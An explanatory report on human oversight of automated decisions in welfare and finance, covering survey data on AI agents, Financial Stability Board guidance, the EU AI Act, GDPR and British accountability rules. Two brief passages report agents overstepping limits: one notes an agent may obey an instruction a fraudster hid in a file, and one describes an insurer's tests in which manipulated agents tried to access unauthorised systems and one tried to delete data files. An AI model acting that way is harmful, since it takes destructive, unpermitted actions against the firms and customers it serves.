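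An appeal also needs someone with the power to change the result. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), human assessors cannot override the results of an Australian program that assesses people's support needs, and a tribunal can only order another assessment by the same program. If that is right, a claimant can win the appeal and still receive the same result.

People are entitled to expect a government to follow its own laws, even when its calculations are correct. Averaging would have given the right answer for a person who earned the same amount every fortnight, but the government still had no proper legal basis for a debt that rested on averaging alone.

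Other decisions have no correct answer, so their accuracy cannot be measured. Whether a museum grant relates to diversity depends on how the person asking defines the word, and whether the grant deserves public money is a political choice. A more capable model could apply a minister's definition more consistently, but that would not give the minister the right to adopt the definition, and voters cannot hold a model accountable in an election.

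Automation can sometimes make responsibility clearer, because a parliament can read and debate a written formula but not the private habits of thousands of officials. Australia's Royal Commission wanted agencies to publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Publication would help most with systems like Robodebt, whose rule can be stated in one sentence. Publishing a language model's instructions would show people what an agency had asked the model to do, but not how the model would answer in their case.

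### A success, and what scandals cannot measure

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to its poorest rural residents but had no up-to-date register of who they were. Researchers trained a machine-learning model to estimate poverty from mobile phone use and checked its estimates against surveys. In *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (2022), Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues report that the model wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer eligible people than the government's other options, which were to choose recipients by where they lived.

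A complete register of households would have done better than the model, but Togo did not have one. The method could also miss people without phones. But the researchers compared the model with realistic alternatives and measured whom each would leave out, which Australia and Michigan did not do before they began sending demands. An error in Togo could leave a poor family without help, which is serious, but nobody was accused of fraud or had money taken from their wages because of one.

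The three scandals are famous because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often government systems fail. Amnesty International (2026) describes human rights violations linked to automated risk profiling in several European countries, but a campaign group looks for cases of harm. Systems that work attract few lawsuits. Some harmful systems also go unnoticed, especially if they refuse people who never learn they were eligible. Errors in a claimant's favour are even less likely to reach a court.

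Estimating the failure rate would require a list of all the systems in use, including routine ones. Amnesty recommended a public register of this kind to the Dutch government in 2021. Auditors could draw systems from the list at random and have independent staff decide a sample of each system's cases again. They should do the same for decisions officials make without a computer, since otherwise nobody would know whether removing the system would help.

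## What financial firms report and what the rules require

Banks and insurers rarely publish lists of the AI systems they use, so most evidence on how much they delegate to AI comes from questionnaires they fill in themselves. In the latest British survey, most firms report using AI agents, but very few let an agent make sensitive decisions alone. Legislators and regulators rely on the people still involved in those decisions to intervene when necessary, but their rules do more to give these people the ability and authority to intervene than to give them a reason to.

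### How much firms say they delegate

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey British financial firms about AI roughly every two years. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms. Of the AI uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of these were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions but had to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

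That figure counts uses, not decisions. A bank might have 50 AI systems, of which 49 each help staff with 20 decisions a day, while one blocks 9,000 suspicious card payments a day by itself. Only 2% of this bank's uses are autonomous, but they account for about 90% of the decisions.

The two regulators published their next survey in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which had detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

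| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm could appear in several rows, and 2% of the 105 firms is about two. The 2024 figure was a share of uses and this one is a share of firms, so comparing them does not show whether autonomy has grown.

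The bottom row also leaves out some delegation. If a bank's rules let an agent refund card fees of up to £50, nobody approves the individual refunds, but the bank would probably report the agent in the second row. Firms seem more cautious when the stakes are higher. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year, while 16% already used them for automated messages to customers and 34% expected to.

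According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. People at these firms do not necessarily approve every order, since conventional trading algorithms have placed orders for decades. Such algorithms may not count as agents, and neither may a credit model that automatically declines applicants, so the 9% is not the share of firms whose software makes decisions about customers.

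Worldwide figures are lower. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 52% were adopting agentic AI. This included 29% that were still running pilots and 23% that had gone further. Fintechs (technology-based start-ups and similar firms) made up 58% of the sample, and 57% of them were adopting agentic AI, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. More than a third of the firms had 50 employees or fewer, so the results are a poor guide to the largest banks.

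### Why the answers may flatter the firms

Both surveys probably overstate adoption. The Cambridge survey was voluntary, and its researchers warn that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. Firms may also apply the fashionable label "agent" to tools that only help a person decide, which hardly fit the Financial Stability Board's definition. But the surveys also miss some use, because a head office cannot report the AI tools that employees use without permission.

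The answers on human control deserve more suspicion. British firms were describing their controls to their regulators, and few would volunteer that their reviewers approve everything without reading it. A firm could also be honestly mistaken, for example if its procedures require an officer to approve each loan but head office doesn't know that the officer spends only eight seconds on each one.

Many firms do not understand their own AI systems well. In 2024, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought systems from others, while 34% claimed a complete understanding. By 2026, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网.

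In the same survey, some 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Without monitoring, a bank has no figures to show that its loan officers catch the system's mistakes, even if it sincerely believes they do.

In the Cambridge survey, which firms answered anonymously, 55% of financial firms chose the loss of human oversight as one of the main risks of AI, compared with 42% of regulators. Firms may be more worried because they can see how their staff work with these systems.

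### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board's guidance is the most detailed international attempt to make oversight in finance more than a formality. One of its 12 voluntary practices concerns human oversight. The June 2026 draft listed ways to give overseers the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

Several of the measures would produce information that most firms lack. Under the Financial Stability Board draft, a firm records when people override the AI, looks for patterns in these overrides and uses them to improve the system and the review process. It also assesses whether its overseers are effective. People who did not build the system should monitor it after launch, since its builders might be reluctant to find fault with their own work. Before buying a system, a firm should find out whether the supplier designed it so that people can oversee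 it, and what human checks the supplier makes when it releases a new version.

Under the draft, firms should investigate when people always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which may be rubber-stamping, or override them so often that the agent seems to be pursuing the wrong goal. An investigation has to go beyond the approval rate, which doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and each override 20. Both have a 98% approval rate, but the first officer catches 16 of the wrong recommendations, while the second catches only one and replaces 19 good decisions with bad ones.

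The draft suggests giving each agent its own identifier and recording the important steps it takes between receiving a task and proposing a result, including which databases it opens. An agent checking one bakery's accounts should not read the records of every bakery in town, but a reviewer who saw only the loan proposal couldn't tell whether it had.

The list does less to protect staff's authority to override the system. A bank that followed it would reward good oversight decisions and help staff understand the system's limits, but could still require a manager's signature for every override and none for an approval. Michigan's consultant proposed this arrangement for the state's unemployment agency.

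### From thresholds to triggers

The draft suggested a value threshold for approving agents' transactions. The final version, published on 15 October, adds risk-based triggers for human approval and calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses.

The amount alone is a poor test of which payments a person should review. If an AI agent pays a company's suppliers and needs approval for anything above €20,000, a person would have to approve a €60,000 rent payment that goes to the same landlord on the first of every month and carries little risk. No one would review a €4,000 payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday, though it could easily be fraud. A risk-based trigger could send every new or changed bank account to a person and let the rent go through.

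Triggers also reduce the number of people needed for human approval. The hypothetical bank with 20,000 decisions a day needed 250 people to review them all at six minutes each. If triggers selected 2% of the decisions, the bank would need only five. But those five would see none of the errors in the other 98%, so the bank would still need random checks to find out whether its triggers worked well.

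The Board also removed a recommendation that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel procedures to them. The final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reports. The change is sensible. A manager who has watched a new loan officer handle 50 files well can usually trust that officer with the next one, because the officer knows that inventing a figure would mean dismissal and will ask about anything strange. An agent with the same record may still obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in the next file. Dismissal does not deter agents, and every copy of the agent has the same weakness.

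One of the Board's case studies supports the warning. DIGIT describes tests at a large life insurance company in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The tests took place before these agents could do any damage. They support restricting what an agent can access more than adding someone to approve its results, because an agent could delete a file before anyone reviewed its work.

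### What the industry and its critics made of it

Large firms liked the draft. JPMorganChase said it was "strongly aligned" with the Board's approach. In a July 2026 letter, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other capital-markets firms, welcomed the draft as part of a globally consistent approach to AI and stressed how long its members had already been using AI (GFMA, 2026).

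Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, saw the voluntary approach as the main problem. It argued that a firm with a commercial reason to move fast could choose among the listed practices to produce a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing". The industry's approval is consistent with this criticism, since firms would probably have objected more loudly if they had expected the guidance to be expensive.

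The final version partly addresses the criticism, because risk-based triggers are more specific than a general request for appropriate oversight and a supervisor can ask to see them. But the practices are still not binding, and firms may adapt them to their size and risks. A bank could therefore, without breaking any of the Board's rules, set its triggers so high that they almost never apply.

The guidance treats case-by-case approval as one of several forms of oversight, so it is compatible with the doubts about human-in-the-loop oversight that Alexander reported in May 2026 among executives at the Bank of England and the Board itself. It also states that institutions and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. How much that protects a customer depends on whether any law imposes consequences on those held accountable.

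### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, price their life and health insurance, or help a public authority decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The provider must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias.

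A separate article requires deployers, such as the bank or benefits office that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". Together, the two provisions cover ability and authority quite well on paper. The branch employee who could only leave a comment when the system confused the bakery with a bankrupt firm would not have enough authority to satisfy them.

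The Act does much less about incentives. A provider can build an override button, but the bank decides whether to judge its officers by how many files they close per day. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. These fines give the bank a strong reason to employ an overseer without giving that person any particular reason to disagree with the system. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could also reject discriminatory advice but had no financial reason to do so.

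The rules also cover fewer economic decisions than people often assume. The credit provision protects natural persons, so if the bakery is a limited company, a system that scores only the company falls outside it. A system that scores the owner as guarantor could still be covered. Share trading, shop prices, supplier contracts and interest rates are not on the list, and the rules make an exception for detecting financial fraud.

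The Act would probably not cover Robodebt or MiDAS, even though both government systems did great harm. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. Robodebt and MiDAS did little more than execute such rules. The Dutch childcare model, which learned from past applications, would almost certainly count as high-risk.

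None of these duties applies yet. Lenders and benefits offices were due to comply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027.

### The GDPR and the score that counted as a decision

Until then, the main European protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Like the AI Act's credit provision, Article 22 covers only individuals, not companies.

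The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a person whose work changes nothing, since a bank could avoid the article if an officer's click on each file were enough to make the decision no longer solely automated. European data protection authorities anticipated this. Their guidelines require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture does not count. As with the AI Act, the test is mostly about ability and authority, so an officer who could overturn a refusal but would lose a bonus by doing so might well pass it.

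The *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 closed a second loophole in the article. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. When the applicant asked the bureau for an explanation, it gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision.

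The Court of Justice rejected this argument for any score on which a lender draws strongly. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. The lender would not know how the bureau had calculated the score, and the bureau would have no duty to explain it because it had supposedly decided nothing. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so in practice the bureau was making the decision.

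The judgment gives a legal meaning to rubber-stamping. If a lender refuses 99 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, the score has probably determined the outcome, even if an officer signs every refusal. If officers read the accounts and accept 30 of those 100, the lender can much more credibly claim that it made the decisions itself. The court did not set a percentage, and setting one could do harm, because a lender might tell its officers to reverse some scores just to look independent. The field studies of overrides showed that lending decisions get worse when officers reverse the wrong scores.

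In February 2025, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The case concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or a court must weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

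EU consumer credit law now goes further for ordinary borrowers. Under a directive that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer signed the decision. The consumer can get an explanation, state their view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. However, the directive does not require the reviewer to be independent, so the reviewer may work under the same targets as the person who refused the loan.

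### American guidance on model risk

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. American banking regulators have instead concentrated on models, the quantitative methods that banks use to estimate things like loan losses. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to subject every important model to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can get the model changed.

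The 2011 guidance said that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence", almost the same three conditions that the Financial Stability Board adopted fifteen years later. It recommended creating those incentives by separating challengers from the people who develop the model, rewarding good work through pay, and building a bank culture that supports challengers. The AI Act contains nothing this concrete about incentives.

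However, these challengers examine models rather than individual decisions. A specialist might discover that a bank's model underestimates seasonal businesses and have it corrected, which would help every bakery that applies afterwards, but the bakery owner the bank refused last month would not hear about it. The guidance also does not require anyone to read an applicant's file before the model's decision takes effect.

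In April 2026, the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version that excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing so quickly. They still expect banks to run these systems safely, but the guidance that best describes independent challenge no longer covers the systems that act with the least human direction.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal or that they can ask for those reasons. The law also covers business loans, so an incorporated bakery in Ohio could get reasons that a similar company in Germany could not get under Article 22. It does not entitle the bakery to a human reviewer. Reasons help when the applicant can correct a factual mistake, such as someone else's unpaid debt on the bakery's record, but they are less useful when the problem is a bad model.

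### Making a named manager answer for the system

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its financial regulators oversee AI through their existing rules, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI in FS* (2026). For banks, these include model risk principles from 2023 that were written to cover features of AI. The regulators planned to refine these principles during 2026, and firms wanted more practical guidance, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). In November 2026, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms and technology providers that develop AI agents for financial services.

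The most distinctive British rule makes senior managers personally accountable. Each large firm must show which manager is responsible for which part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for the part where it happened, provided they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

One example of how this works predates the current wave of AI. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank had properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. He had the authority to delay the move and had relied too much on the supplier's assurances. Four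 in five British firms now rely mainly on such assurances for the AI systems they buy.

A senior manager is better placed than a loan officer to answer for an AI system, because the manager can hire more reviewers, change how the bank pays them, reject a supplier or switch the system off. The threat of a personal fine gives the manager a reason to do so. Holding the manager accountable also makes it less likely that a loan officer with 15 seconds per file will be blamed for a system someone else chose.

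The weak point is managers' ability to oversee these systems. A manager who sees only monthly summaries cannot tell whether a particular refusal was fair, and many firms only partly understand their systems. A manager can also prepare a defence instead of preventing harm. Because the law requires reasonable steps, a file of policies and signed certificates, of the kind Knight Capital's chief executive signed, has some value as a defence even if nobody tests the controls.

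Accountability weakens when too many people share it. In the 2024 British survey, 84% of firms that used AI had someone accountable for their overall AI framework. For individual uses and their results, 72% of firms held executives accountable, 64% developers and data scientists, and 57% the business staff who used the system. Most firms named at least three people or groups. If a credit model fails, the executive can say the developers tested it, and the developers can say the lending department accepted the results.

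Firms and regulators disagree about who should be accountable. The Cambridge survey covered this question with all three sides of the industry.

| Preferred answer | Financial firms | AI suppliers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the regulated financial firm | 18% | 16% | 38% |
| Shared accountability | 22% | 24% | 9% |
| Decide case by case | 35% | 39% | not given |

Firms prefer an answer that leaves their own share of responsibility open, and they have a fair argument, since a bank cannot see inside a supplier's model and may not be told when it changes. But the customer has no contract with the supplier, and only the bank can decide not to use the model. Holding the bank responsible first, and letting it recover losses from the supplier under their contract, gives the bank a reason to ask harder questions before buying.

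### Case review, accountable managers and appeals

European law relies most on people who can correct individual decisions, before or after they take effect, while the British approach relies more on managers. To illustrate the difference, suppose a bank's system makes 10,000 personal loan decisions a year and gets 400 wrong, refusing 200 sound borrowers and approving 200 bad ones.

Reviewers who see every file catch 40% of errors, but also wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. An accountable manager corrects no files, but after six months finds the cause of half the errors and has it fixed. Under a right of appeal, 10% of wrongly refused applicants appeal, and 80% of those succeed.

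| Approach | Wrong refusals corrected or prevented | Bad loans corrected or prevented | New errors | Errors left in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every file | 80 | 80 | 96 | 336 |
| Accountable manager | 50 | 50 | 0 | 300 |
| Appeals | 16 | 0 | 0 | 384 |

The ranking would change under other assumptions. If the reviewers never changed a correct decision to a wrong one, only 240 errors would remain, and case review would be the best of the three. But in the second year, the manager's correction would apply from January and leave 200 errors. A manager who never discovered the cause would prevent no errors, and would be unlikely to discover it unless someone read files or listened to complaints.

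Few people use appeals, and appeals miss the bad loans. Their advantage is that applicants already have an incentive to challenge a wrong decision, while other approaches have to create one. Applicants also often know facts that the bank does not. But appeals improve decisions only if the person who hears them has the applicant's information, the power to change the result and no reason to protect the first decision.

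The case for reviewing a decision before it takes effect is much stronger for housing benefit than for a credit card, because a person with no other income cannot wait for a later correction. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), and American welfare agencies have since had to offer a hearing before they stop a recipient's payments.

Supervisors could connect the three approaches by requiring banks to report how often appeals succeed and on what grounds. A bank could then no longer treat each appeal as an isolated complaint, and its accountable manager could not claim ignorance of a fault that customers had repeatedly proved. Regulators would also need staff who understand these reports. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of regulators were only exploring AI for their own work or not using it, and their most common difficulty, apart from poor data, was a lack of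 training.
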